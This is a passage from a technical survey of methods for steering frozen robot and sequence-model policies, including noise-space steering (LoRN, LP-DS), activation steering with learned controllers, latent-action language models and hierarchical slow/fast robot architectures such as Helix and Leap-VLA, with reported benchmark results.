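Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise, d is a direction of length 1 that the upper layer chooses, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how much control the upper layer has. The noise contributes (1 − s²)N to the expected squared length and the chosen direction contributes s²N, so the total is N for every s.

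One experiment tested whether the noise's length matters by comparing LoRN with a rule that adds the chosen direction to the full Gaussian sample. The two rules can produce noise in the same direction, but the additive rule makes it longer. Upper layers were trained separately for each rule, and s could reach 0.9. LoRN succeeded 46.4% of the time at putting a mustard bottle in a bin and 36.9% at putting a marker in a mug, compared with 25.8% and 3.3% for the unsteered policy. The additive rule produced noise about 1.7 times the typical length and never succeeded at either task.

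### Dimension

An upper layer that set every video noise value separately would have to choose 506,880 numbers at each decision. In LoRN it chooses 32. A fixed matrix P, drawn at random before training, turns these 32 numbers u into a full-sized direction:

d = Pu / ‖u‖

Each of the 32 columns of P is a complete noise pattern, so the upper layer can change every noise value, but only by combining these patterns. The number of patterns, r, is the rank of the subspace.

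A random subspace this small might seem unlikely to contain anything useful. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the risk. Consider all noise vectors of the typical length, and let p be the share of them that would improve the expected return by at least some chosen amount in a given state. The subspace contains r independent random vectors of that length, one for each pattern before the procedure makes the patterns perpendicular. Each misses the useful share with probability 1 − p. If the subspace contains no useful noise, all r of them must have missed, so

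P(no useful noise in the subspace) ≤ (1 − p)^r

With p = 0.05, a subspace of rank 32 misses at most about 19% of the time, and one of rank 64 misses at most about 4% of the time. With p = 0.2, a subspace of rank 32 misses less than 0.1% of the time. The total number of noise values does not appear in the bound.

But the bound depends on p, which Liu and colleagues did not measure on any robot task. If useful noise were as rare as it was at the failing moments in Gökmen and colleagues' study, with p near 10⁻²², then (1 − p)³² would be almost exactly 1 and the bound would be useless. The bound also concerns only whether useful noise exists in the subspace and, like invertibility, does not show whether the upper layer will find it.

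World-action models have two noise inputs, one for video and one for actions, so Liu and colleagues also had to decide which to steer. They redrew one input while holding the other fixed and measured how much the actions changed. On the three models they tested, redrawing the video noise changed the actions 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as redrawing the action noise did. This check requires no rewards or training, so engineers can run it before choosing an input.

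The following average success rates cover ten combinations of model and task, with three training runs for each learned method.

| Model | Tasks | Unsteered | DSRL, action noise | LoRN, action noise | LoRN, video noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Edge | 4 | 36% | 40% | 37% | 64% |
| DreamZero-14B | 4 | 45% | 50% | 52% | 77% |
| DreamZero-5B | 2 | 52% | 69% | 60% | 64% |
| All ten combinations | 10 | 43% | 50% | 47% | 69% |

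Steering video noise with LoRN improved on the unsteered models by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for DSRL. The low-rank construction alone cannot explain this, because LoRN gained about 4 points when applied to action noise, less than DSRL. The large gain came from steering video noise, the more influential input, which LoRN's control of length and dimension made possible. But steering video noise lowered DreamZero-5B's success at moving a moka pot from 56% to 48%, while DSRL raised it to 69%.

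The evidence on the number of dimensions is weaker than the evidence on scale. On the marker task, Cosmos3-Edge's success rose from 9.3% at rank 4 to 32.6% at rank 16 and 43.3% at rank 32, so too few dimensions clearly hurt. Raising the rank from 32 to 256 made no consistent difference on any of four tasks. DSRL's failure on the video input doesn't show whether too many dimensions hurt, because noise of 0.003 times the typical length would probably have failed with any number of them. On smaller policies, where the action noise has 28 to 1,600 values, LoRN usually learned faster than DSRL early on but finished within three points of it on all ten tasks with π0 and Diffusion Policy.

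Replacing the matrix of random patterns after training can make steering fail. The initial choice of matrix matters little, since upper layers trained with five different matrices all improved on the unsteered policy. But when Liu and colleagues swapped the matrix under a trained upper layer, its success on the marker task fell from 45.4% to 3.8% with one replacement and 10.0% with another, because the layer had learned to choose its 32 numbers for the original matrix.

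### Limiting the drift from the prior

Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, keep the noise close to what the lower layer received in training. Their method, LP-DS, draws ordinary Gaussian noise ε and lets the upper layer add a shift:

z = ε + Δ(s, ε)

The upper layer maximises the estimated return subject to a limit δ on the average of ‖Δ‖², the squared size of the shift. Training enforces the limit by subtracting λ(‖Δ‖² − δ) from the estimated return, raising λ when the average is above δ and lowering it when the average is below. Wang and colleagues' penalty in the first section had a fixed λ, so they had to guess its strength in advance. In LP-DS, the designer instead chooses δ, which limits how far the noise may drift on average. For small, smooth shifts, half the average squared shift approximates the KL divergence of the shifted noise from the prior.

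Simsir and Oguz tested DSRL and LP-DS on a simulated running cheetah with the limit on the latent's length loosened to 100, far beyond DSRL's usual range. DSRL's latents grew longer and longer and its performance collapsed, while LP-DS remained stable. This shows what the usual limit prevents more than how DSRL normally behaves. On a simulated walker, under standard settings, LP-DS earned a return of about 5,000, compared with about 4,000 for the best alternative.

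The limit also preserves variety. Simsir and Oguz trained a policy to reach any of four equally good goals and then steered it. With δ = 0.01, it still reached all four. With δ = 0.05, it reached several by more direct paths, and with δ = 0.1, it settled on one. DSRL settled on one immediately. Variety is useful to a robot whose preferred route may later be blocked, but this result shows that pursuing reward can reduce it. Simsir and Oguz used δ = 0.35 in most of their benchmark experiments, although the same value can have different effects in different noise spaces.

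On a real Franka arm, with an upper layer trained in simulation, LP-DS raised success from 18 to 33 out of 40 attempts at picking up and placing a cube, and from 11 to 17 out of 20 at hanging a mug. These trials did not include DSRL, so they are stronger evidence for steering in general than for the drift limit.

A drift limit helps with scale but can worsen the sensitivity problem. At the failing moments that Gökmen and colleagues studied, suitable noise was about 20 units longer than a typical sample, so the squared shift had to be at least about 390. A total limit of 0.35 rules that out, and so does a limit of 0.35 per noise value, which allows only 112 across all 320 values. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they adapted LP-DS to Cosmos3-Edge's video noise. The noise stayed within about 5% of its normal length, but the success rate hardly rose above the unsteered policy's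 and sometimes fell below it.

### Training a smoother latent space

Zhang and colleagues change the lower layer's training so that it has a better input than noise. Their Parameterized Diffusion Policy still starts from random noise, but it also receives a skill code z that describes the whole movement. As in the skill-code methods described earlier, a variational autoencoder learns the codes from demonstrations. An extra term then arranges them:

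L_geo = average of (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − κ dᵢⱼ)²

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the paths of demonstrations i and j, ignoring differences in speed, and κ is a scaling constant. The term gives similar movements nearby codes, so a small step in the latent space should change the movement only slightly.

The Parameterized Diffusion Policy was tested on changes that ruled out most of the demonstrated strategies, such as a barrier across the usual path to a drawer. For each task, one demonstrated strategy still worked in two of the three changed scenes, and none worked in the third. Every method received one new successful demonstration for each changed scene. Across four tasks and 12 scenes, the Parameterized Diffusion Policy succeeded 92.0% of the time by adjusting only z. An ordinary diffusion policy, with its noise optimised to match the same demonstration, succeeded 21.5% of the time. On a real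 robot opening a drawer, the Parameterized Diffusion Policy scored 5/5 in each of the three changed scenes, while the ordinary policy scored 3/5, 1/5 and 2/5.

Removing the geometric term cut success from 100% to 11.7% in the hardest version of the drawer-closing task, and from 82.5% to 62.5% in a task that required the robot to pick up a cup by one of its handles.

However, the smooth space was hard to search from scratch. In the drawer task, 100 optimisation steps from a random z reached only 2.5% success, while the encoder's first guess at z from the new demonstration gave 98.3% without further optimisation. Most of the benefit in that task therefore came from having a demonstration of the solution and an encoder that could map it to a suitable z. A robot that meets a new obstacle would not have this help if no one could demonstrate a way around it. The method also requires training the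 lower layer with the code from the beginning, so it cannot be applied to a policy that has already been trained and frozen without the code.

### Retraining the lower layer

If no acceptable noise produces the right action, engineers can change the lower layer itself. *OGPO* retrains the entire policy with reinforcement learning. A critic first learns from all the robot's stored experience. The algorithm then takes a stored state, generates a group of action chunks from it and gives each chunk a score:

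A = Q(s, a) − average Q of the group

The algorithm adjusts the weights at every denoising step to make chunks with positive scores more likely. Generating chunks requires only computing time, so the algorithm can try many of them for every real movement. It doesn't need to send gradients back through the denoising steps.

According to *OGPO*, steering learns quickly when the original policy covers the best actions well, but struggles to find new behaviour. The paper reports that full retraining greatly outperformed steering and learned corrections, and that retraining brought poorly trained policies to nearly full success without keeping any expert demonstrations in the training data.

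Retraining has no special way to find very rare actions, so a chunk with a probability of 10⁻²² will not appear in its first group either. But each update changes f, which an upper layer that steers through noise cannot do. The next group then comes from a slightly different policy, and the robot can move away from its original behaviour in stages.

Retraining, however, requires access to the policy's weights and far more memory, and it can undo what an existing upper layer has learned. Liu and colleagues warn that it can also weaken a large model's existing abilities. The policy can learn to exploit errors in the critic, so *OGPO* adds several safeguards.

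Engineers can combine fine-tuning with steering. Liu and colleagues wanted π0.5 to pick up a cube with one arm, pass it to the other and put it in a bowl. The released policy failed in all 120 simulated episodes and all ten real attempts, so they fine-tuned it on 50 scripted demonstrations, froze it again and trained an upper layer to choose its noise. Fine-tuning brought the success rate in simulation to 43.6%, and steering raised it to 73.6%. On the real robot, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts without steering and 8 of 10 with it. Liu and colleagues did not try to steer the released policy on this task, so some noise might have worked without the demonstrations.

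## Can a controller steer a sequence model through its activations?

A controller can steer a small sequence model through its activations well enough to solve tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning fails. Similar methods have improved larger language and robot models, but in those experiments it is harder to tell where the improvement comes from.

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. In a language model, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words). Kobayashi and colleagues at Google used observations and actions instead. They trained a model to predict other agents' next actions, froze it, and trained a second network, the controller, to alter its residual stream. Unlike noise steering, which chooses the policy's input, the controller changes the model's intermediate results.

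### Predicting agents with hidden goals

The agents in the recordings had to visit coloured cells in a set order, and stepping on the wrong colour ended the episode. In the first environment, they moved one cell at a time on a seven-by-seven grid with eight colours and four walls. In the second, a simulated four-legged ant had the same task on a smaller grid with four colours, and each action set the torque on its eight joints. The recordings contained the agents' observations and actions, but not which colours they were looking for.

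In the grid world, the colours always came in the same four pairs, so each goal was a pair. The training tasks had three goals and the test task had six. For the ant, each goal was a single colour, with three goals in the training tasks and four in the test task. In both environments, none of the transitions between goals in the test task appeared in any training task.

Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a linear controller between two blocks of the frozen model:

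e ← e + Ue

Here e is the vector of activations and U is a matrix. A fixed vector would push the model in the same direction in every situation, but Ue depends on e, so the push can change with the agent's surroundings. The researchers first trained one matrix for each goal, using recordings labelled with the true goals. Switching these matrices on in the right order solved the test tasks at a high rate without changing the model's weights. The frozen model could therefore already pursue each goal, even in an unfamiliar order.

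### Learning the codes and when to switch

Real recordings rarely come with such labels, so Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the labels with a network they call a metacontroller. At each step, its encoder proposes a code z̃ₜ of eight numbers. A switching unit then computes βₜ, between 0 and 1, and mixes the proposal with the code already in use:

zₜ = βₜ · z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) · zₜ₋₁

A decoder turns zₜ into the matrix Uₜ. Suppose one number in the current code is 2 and the proposed value is −1. With β = 0 the number stays at 2, with β = 1 it becomes −1, and with β = 0.25 it becomes 1.25. If β stays near 0 and occasionally jumps to 1, each code lasts for many steps and works as a skill code.

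Training minimises

L = Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ) + α KL( N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

As in SPiRL's loss, the first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises information in the codes. Here the steered model predicts the recorded action aₜ from the observations o and codes z so far, and the encoder draws its proposals from a Gaussian with mean μₜ and variance Σₜ.

During training, the encoder reads the whole recording, including the future. An agent's first steps may fit a trip to red as well as a trip to green, so the base model can't reliably predict what follows, and the encoder can improve the prediction by supplying the goal. Supplying information raises the KL term, but when the switching unit does not use a proposal, the encoder can output the standard Gaussian, which adds nothing to that term. Sending a new code only when the goal changes therefore improves the prediction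 with the smallest increase in the KL term. This probably explains why the metacontroller learned to switch rarely, although the loss has no term that penalises switching. In the published examples, β jumps to 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent turns to a new goal.

The codes also had some effect outside the situations they came from. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that had taken the ant to a particular colour, then imposed them 30 steps into episodes with new layouts. The ant reached the chosen colour 36% of the time, versus 23% without the intervention. For two colours that never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. These improvements are modest, but the researchers drew the codes at random from other layouts and didn't search for the best ones.

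### Reinforcement learning over the codes

A working agent has no recording of its own future to read. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore replaced the encoder with a new policy, which chooses z from the residual stream up to the present. This policy is the upper layer. The sequence model, the decoder and the switching unit stay frozen and together form the lower layer. The method, which they call internal reinforcement learning, runs as follows:

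1. The upper layer draws a code z.
2. The decoder turns z into U, and the sequence model chooses actions using e + Ue in place of e.
3. The code stays in use until β passes a threshold, and then the upper layer draws another.
4. At the end of the episode, the upper layer receives a reward of 1 if the agent reached every goal in order, and 0 otherwise.

This is the latent-action problem with decisions of varying length. The switching unit is part of the lower layer, so the upper layer cannot cancel a goal partway through, even if circumstances change.

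The codes reduce the number of choices. An ant episode can last 500 steps with eight torques each, or 4,000 numbers. With one code per goal, the upper layer chooses 32 numbers.

When the pretrained model sampled its actions one by one, it completed the test task about once in a million attempts. Even a million episodes would have a 37% chance of containing no successes. Standard reinforcement learning therefore had almost no successes to learn from, and it failed. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. The results are medians over 30 runs, with three metacontrollers for each of ten pretrained models. The ant's scores are relative to the expert that produced the recordings, and that expert completed the test task only 70% of the time.

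Three other methods also failed to learn within a million episodes, including CompILE, an earlier way of learning skill codes from unlabelled recordings, and a metacontroller that chose a new code at every step. This metacontroller succeeded fairly often at the start but did not improve. Long-lasting codes therefore helped the agent learn from its successes as well as find them. The only reward came at the end of an episode, so the agent had to work out which of its choices had earned it, and this is much harder with hundreds of choices than with four.

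The models were small, trained from scratch on tasks built from separate goals, and tested on one task per environment. The metacontroller also needed cleaner recordings than the base model did. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage they report. Internet text does not divide so neatly into goals, and they have not tested whether a metacontroller would find useful codes in a large language model.

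### Freezing the base model

The third failed method trained the base model and the metacontroller together, using the same loss. The success rate of upper layers that used the resulting codes stayed close to zero.

To find out why, Kobayashi and colleagues varied α and compared how much information the codes carried with how well the steered model predicted actions. An example with invented numbers shows what they were looking for:

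| Use of codes | Prediction loss | Information | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code for the whole episode | 20 | 4 | 20 + 4α |
| One code per goal | 10 | 6 | 10 + 6α |
| A new code at every step | 9 | 16 | 9 + 16α |

One code per goal has the lowest total for any α between 0.1 and 5, so training is likely to find it. The frozen models behaved like this example. A little more information greatly improved the predictions once the switches matched the goal changes.

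With joint training, this advantage disappeared. For most values of α, the metacontroller switched only once, at the beginning. Presumably the base model, whose weights could now change, learned to produce a whole plan from a single code. Such a code can be enough to predict a recording well, but an upper layer cannot rearrange the goals inside it.

In the grid world, the jointly trained networks started from random weights, so that comparison removed both pretraining and freezing. The ant comparison is better evidence for freezing because its base model started from pretrained weights and then continued to change. Joint training can still work when something else gives the codes their meaning, as the human-written rewards did in Matthews and colleagues' NetHack agent.

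### Why a readable goal may be a poor handle

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Kobayashi and colleagues trained probes to identify an agent's current goal in the grid world. Accuracy jumped from about 30% to about 50% near the middle of the model and stayed fairly high up to the last block. No probe could be right every time, because the goal is often ambiguous early in a trip.

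The matrices that steered towards each goal worked best near the middle of the model and less well near the output, even though probes could still detect the goal there.

A tiny model of the cart at the fork shows how this can happen. Its residual stream holds two numbers, e = (g, a). The goal g is 1 for the right branch and −1 for the left, and the action a starts at 0. The first block writes g, and the second adds g to a. The output depends only on a. A probe can read g after either block.

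If the controller reverses the sign of g after the first block, (1, 0) becomes (−1, 0). The second block then produces (−1, −1), and the cart goes left. If the controller instead reverses the sign after the second block, (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1), and the cart still goes right. The goal can still be read from the activations, but no later computation uses it.

A controller near the output could change the action directly, but it would have to repeat the earlier blocks' computation, because the right action in the grid world depends on the agent's position and the walls. Kobayashi and colleagues similarly argue that the model needs several blocks to turn a goal into a particular move. Longer training made their mid-model controllers more effective, but training beyond 100,000 steps made probes near the output less accurate.

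Other researchers have found the same gap in larger models. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe could read from Google's language model Gemma whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, but pushing along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the model's risk choices. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that, in medical language models, a probe's confidence about a case was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). About 88% of the signal overlapped with computation the task needed, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. For robots, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that probes could recover, more than 99% of the time, how a model had linked its instructions to the scene, so the failures arose later, as the model produced an action.

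Conversely, a vector can steer a model even when a probe can't read the information in it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a language model carry out a particular task. Some steered the model with over 90% accuracy even though translating them into the model's vocabulary gave incoherent words. In five of ten such cases, a more powerful probe could read the information, so the first probe was sometimes just too simple. A later section discusses the implications for overseeing agents with probes.

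### Latent actions in language models

Many methods for steering language models add one fixed vector to the activations throughout a response. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that this is poorly suited to multi-step reasoning, because recalling an idea and checking it require different changes to the activations. A controller that changes its latent over time avoids this problem.

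In *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a controller for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open language model. Their system, CoLA, has three parts. An encoder reads the text so far and the next token, and picks a code from a fixed list. A "world model", built from Llama, learns to predict that token from the earlier text and the code. A policy then learns to choose codes without access to the next token. Reinforcement learning updates only the policy, leaving the world model frozen.

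CoLA trained its codes and world model together, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in their failed baseline. But each CoLA code lasts for only one token, so CoLA's success does not show that joint training can discover long-lasting codes.

On MATH500, a set of math problems, CoLA scored 42.4 after reinforcement learning, and the ordinary model scored 38.2. Most of this lead cannot come from reinforcement learning over codes, because CoLA already led by 41.0 to 36.0 after fine-tuning. CoLA also had a 2-billion-parameter policy on top of the 8-billion-parameter world model, and had trained on a further 200 billion tokens. Searching over possible answers raised CoLA's score to 68.2 and the ordinary model's to about 63.

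Two text-based environments give better evidence about the reinforcement learning itself. ALFWorld sets household tasks and ScienceWorld sets simple experiments.

| Model | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fine-tuned | 68.6 | 67.9 | 17.0 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | 68.6 | 71.6 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
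| CoLA, fine-tuned | 75.7 | 70.9 | 24.7 | 20.4 |
| CoLA, after reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 74.6 | 28.4 | 21.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised CoLA's score by an average of 2.8 points and the ordinary model's by 0.7. The advantage is small, but CoLA gained at least as much as the ordinary model in every column.

The frozen world model made a larger difference when the reward was flawed. Language models can learn to exploit errors in a reward model, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. Jia and colleagues removed this penalty and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of a version trained with it. CoLA's answers won 52.7% of the comparisons on average, so removing the penalty did not make them worse. The ordinary model's answers won only 3.5%. When asked for the longest river in Africa, the ordinary model requested clarification, while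 CoLA named the Nile. Jia and colleagues used only one base model and acknowledge that their method needs broader tests.

*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two models that handle images and text, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The policy chooses among 128 codes instead of about 152,000 tokens. A language model graded its answers in role-playing and personalised conversation about 4% higher on average than those from token-by-token reinforcement learning.

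Like CoLA, this policy still makes one choice per token. For a typical answer of 200 tokens, the codes cut the number of possible sequences from about 10¹⁰³⁶ to about 10⁴²¹. Kobayashi and colleagues' codes also reduce the number of decisions, and their method failed without that reduction. The language-model experiments therefore don't test this reduction, the most distinctive part of their method, at scale.

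### Concept neurons in robot models

Vision-language-action models may still represent concepts such as "slow" after robot training. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for these concepts in single neurons. Part of each block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for input x, and wᵢ is the vector that neuron contributes. Translating wᵢ into the model's vocabulary gives a list of tokens, and a neuron whose list contains many words about slowness is a candidate for "slow". To steer the model, the researchers chose a group of such neurons and held their activations at a constant value, which required no rewards or retraining.

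In simulation, they steered OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ten tasks. Activating "fast" neurons produced movements 27.73% larger on average than activating "slow" ones, although the effect varied widely with the settings. Activating "up" neurons had almost no effect in early blocks (average displacement 0.007) but a clear one in late blocks (0.086), close to the effect of using all blocks (0.098). Kobayashi and colleagues' controllers worked best in the middle blocks. A likely reason is that height and speed describe the movement itself, while the model needs several more blocks to turn a distant goal into a movement.

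For tests on a real arm, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, on demonstrations that varied in height or speed. Steering with "low" neurons lowered the arm's path and steering with "slow" neurons reduced its speed, both more than adding the word to the instruction did. "High" and "fast" neurons had little effect, possibly because the model's normal movements were already high and fast. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered commands while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done. Each condition had ten runs, and the researchers measured height and speed but not whether steering helped the robot finish its task.

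The neurons' meanings were also unstable. A neuron linked to "up" could behave differently in another model or task, and a "slow" group of neurons could combine caution with being stuck.

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, measured task success directly. They recorded activations from 15 attempts at a task and built a matrix C that keeps patterns typical of success and weakens the rest. Steering changes the activations e to e + s(C − I)e, where s sets the strength. This is Kobayashi and colleagues' linear controller with U = s(C − I), except that U comes from a formula and no upper layer changes it during the task.

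For a single direction in activation space, let p be how strongly the successful attempts used it and q how strongly the failed attempts did, both between 0 and 1. COAST keeps the share

c = 1 / ( 1/p + 1/(1 − q) − 1 )

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the direction is typical of success and c is 0.82. If both are 0.9, the direction does not distinguish success from failure and c is 0.10. Setting s to 0.5 raises these shares to 0.91 and 0.55, which protects activations that the policy needs in both success and failure.

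COAST raised average success by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on a real robot, which made 15 attempts at each of three tasks. It also beat adding a single direction and fine-tuning on the same 15 attempts. But fully trained policies rarely failed on two of the three simulated benchmarks, so Miao and colleagues used versions from early in fine-tuning. More training might have produced part of the gain on those two benchmarks anyway.

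COAST needs successful attempts as well as failed ones. Tasks often shared patterns of failure, and in those cases a matrix fitted on one task could improve performance on another without refitting. The patterns of success mostly differed between tasks, so COAST has little information for steering a policy that never completes the task.

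## Do robots with a slow and a fast layer obey the slow one?

In a robot with a slow and a fast layer, the fast layer mostly follows the slow one's commands if it was trained on the kinds of commands and delays it encounters in use. Without that training, it may ignore a command, act on one that no longer fits the scene, or receive one it cannot carry out.

Engineers give robots a slow and a fast layer because the models that understand instructions best are too slow to control an arm. *OPENHELIX* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites speeds of 1 to 3 decisions a second for an early robot model with 55 billion parameters, and about 50 for a small conventional policy. But small policies cope badly with new objects and wording, so the upper layer is a large vision-language model and the lower layer is a small, fast policy. These upper layers usually learn from demonstrations, often together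 with the lower layer, whereas most of those in earlier sections learned by trial and error to steer a frozen policy.

### How Helix passes commands down

The original Helix, from 2025, has an upper layer of 7 billion parameters and a lower layer of 80 million. The upper layer produces 7 to 9 latent vectors a second and the lower layer produces 200 movement commands, so each vector covers 22 to 29 commands. The upper layer computes the vector from a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and an instruction in words. The lower layer combines the latest vector with its own, more recent camera image and sends out new positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head. The two layers run on separate processors, and the lower layer never waits for a new vector.

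Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people controlling robots remotely. It used another vision-language model to generate, for each clip, an instruction that could have produced it. The instruction reaches the lower layer only through the vector, but the lower layer can often infer the task from its own camera image. The training loss measures only how closely the robot's actions match the recorded ones, so the lower layer learns to use the vector only where doing so improves that match.

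In Helix 02, the lower layer controls the whole body and also uses touch sensors and cameras in the palms. Its output goes to the third layer mentioned in the first section, a network of 10 million parameters that Figure trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement. In one demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help, taking 61 actions over four minutes.

Figure released Helix 2.5 in September 2026. According to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in them without first collecting data there. Pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised the success rate from 8% to 56%, with the architecture and the task-specific data unchanged. This comparison does not measure how closely the fast layer follows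 the slow one.

### A vector that mostly repeats the instruction

Cui and colleagues built an open-source robot model of the same kind to study the link between the layers. Their upper layer was LLaVA, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and their lower layer was a diffusion policy that already worked on its own. They tested the pair on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm receives five instructions in a row. The score is the average number of instructions the arm completes before its first failure.

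The lower layer could not use the vector until a small connector network had learned to translate it into a suitable form. When the researchers trained the connector and the lower layer together from the start, the robot never completed a task, whether or not the upper layer's weights could change. They solved the problem by training the connector on its own first.

They then varied how often the upper layer sent a new vector, from every step of the lower layer to every 60 steps, the maximum length of an attempt. Success hardly changed, even when the objects were moving. To find out why, they compared the vector with the model's representations of individual words while a blue block slid to the left. The closest words named the object, the action and the spatial relation in the instruction. "Right" was closer to the vector than "left" throughout. The vector summarised the instruction and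 barely responded to changes in the scene.

The upper layer's camera image still helped, since removing it lowered the score from 3.45 to 1.77. The vector may have carried information about the scene that stayed constant during an attempt, such as which objects were present.

To fix this, they also trained the system to predict the robot's next movements from the vector alone, which requires information about where things are. The table gives scores over 1,000 sequences, with standard and more elaborately worded instructions.

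| System | Standard wording | Elaborate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layer alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| Both layers | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| Both layers, extra prediction task, new vector every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| Both layers, extra prediction task, new vector every 60 steps | 3.44 | 2.20 |

With standard wording, adding the upper layer made almost no difference. It mainly helped by interpreting unfamiliar wording. The prediction task improved both scores, but a recent vector was still hardly better than an old one. In this system, the vector determines which task the lower layer does, but the lower layer does the moment-to-moment steering itself.

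The upper layer interpreted unfamiliar wording better when its weights were kept frozen and only one added input token was trained. In a smaller test with elaborate instructions, this method scored 2.13, compared with 1.74 for fine-tuning the weights, probably because it left the model's general knowledge of language intact.

### Acting without the command

A lower layer can also bypass a command even when it contains useful information. *DIAL* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an upper layer that predicts what the robot should see 16 steps later. The prediction consists of visual features, which are the numbers a vision-language model converts an image into. The lower layer compares these with the features of the current view and works out which movements lead from the current view to the predicted one.

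The DIAL paper compared DIAL with versions whose lower layer didn't have to rely on the prediction. In some, the lower layer also received the upper layer's other features, which already combined the image and the instruction. In another, the prediction was used only in training. With 100 demonstrations for each of 24 simulated tasks, DIAL succeeded 58.3% of the time and the other versions 47% to 52%. Giving one of those versions an additional direct view of the scene lowered its success rate from 49.6% to 47.2%.

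DIAL concludes that the lower layer bypasses the upper layer's prediction whenever the design allows it. This is related to the posterior collapse described in the section on skill codes. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured the robot's success, not whether a different prediction would change its actions. DIAL's two-stage training may also account for part of the gap in success.

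Tests that change the task but not the scene are more revealing. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar simulated tasks. π0.5 succeeded 95.8% of the time when given reworded instructions, but only 0.8% of the time when given a different task in a familiar scene. For π0, the figures were 90.5% and 0%. The paper's own two-speed system achieved 85.7% and 20.4%. π0 and π0.5 do not run their parts at different speeds, but they also attach an action network to a vision-language model. A policy can appear to understand every rewording if the scene alone identifies the task it practised there.

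### Commands that arrive late

A vector describes the scene at the moment the upper layer received its image, and a more detailed command goes out of date sooner. If a block is sliding along a table at 2 cm a second, "go to the block" remains correct, but "go to the 30 cm mark" is off by 1.5 cm after 0.75 seconds and by 4 cm after two seconds.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect in Leap-VLA, whose upper layer is a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. The upper layer passes on all the features it has computed from the instruction and the image, rather than a single vector. The lower layer computes a new action chunk every half second, reusing these features as context until the next set arrives. When the upper layer sends a context every two seconds, the lower layer works with contexts that are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds old, or 0.75 seconds on average.

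The table shows success on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks, with 500 episodes per result. Each row adds one feature to the training in the row above.

| Training of the lower layer | New context every 0.2 s | Every 1 s | Every 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent contexts only | 97.5% | 82.9% | 61.4% |
| Contexts of varying age | Not tested | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Age of the context as an input | Not tested | 94.5% | 92.9% |
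| Older images partly erased | Not tested | 95.9% | 95.5% |

An average delay of less than a second cut success by more than a third. Training the lower layer with old contexts recovered most of that loss. Figure similarly built the upper layer's usual delay into Helix's training data.

These results seem to contradict those of Cui and colleagues, who found that delay made no difference. The difference probably arises because their vector contained little that could go out of date, while Leap-VLA's context describes the layout of the scene. A robot may therefore tolerate delay because its upper layer contributes little beyond the instruction, so this tolerance alone does not show that the layers are well coordinated.

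Training with old contexts teaches the lower layer to use its own recent images when they conflict with the upper layer's description. This makes it more reliable because it depends less on part of the command. But it gets the instruction only from the upper layer, so if a person changed the instruction just after an update, the lower layer could continue the old task for up to two seconds. A robot that needs to stop quickly would need a separate way to do so.

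Running the lower layer faster does not compensate for an old context. Yang and colleagues had the lower layer compute a new plan every 0.05 seconds instead of every 0.5, with a new context every two seconds. Success fell from 61.4% to 26.9% without the special training and from 95.5% to 91.4% with it. Successive plans were inconsistent, so the movement became jerky. Blending each new plan with what remained of the previous one raised the specially trained policy's success rate to 97.1%.

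The real-robot experiments covered seven tasks with 50 trials each. The specially trained system, whose upper layer ran at every fourth control step, averaged 90%, and a version whose upper layer ran at every step averaged 92%. No real-robot experiment tested old contexts without the special training, and most of the tasks involved objects that stay still until the robot moves them.

### Commands the lower layer cannot carry out

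*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) studies an upper layer that makes plans the lower layer can't carry out. The upper layer turns the first camera image and an instruction into a series of images showing the stages of the task. The lower layer receives the current image and the next image in the plan, and produces movements to get from one to the other. These commands are images rather than latent vectors, but the same problem can arise with either.

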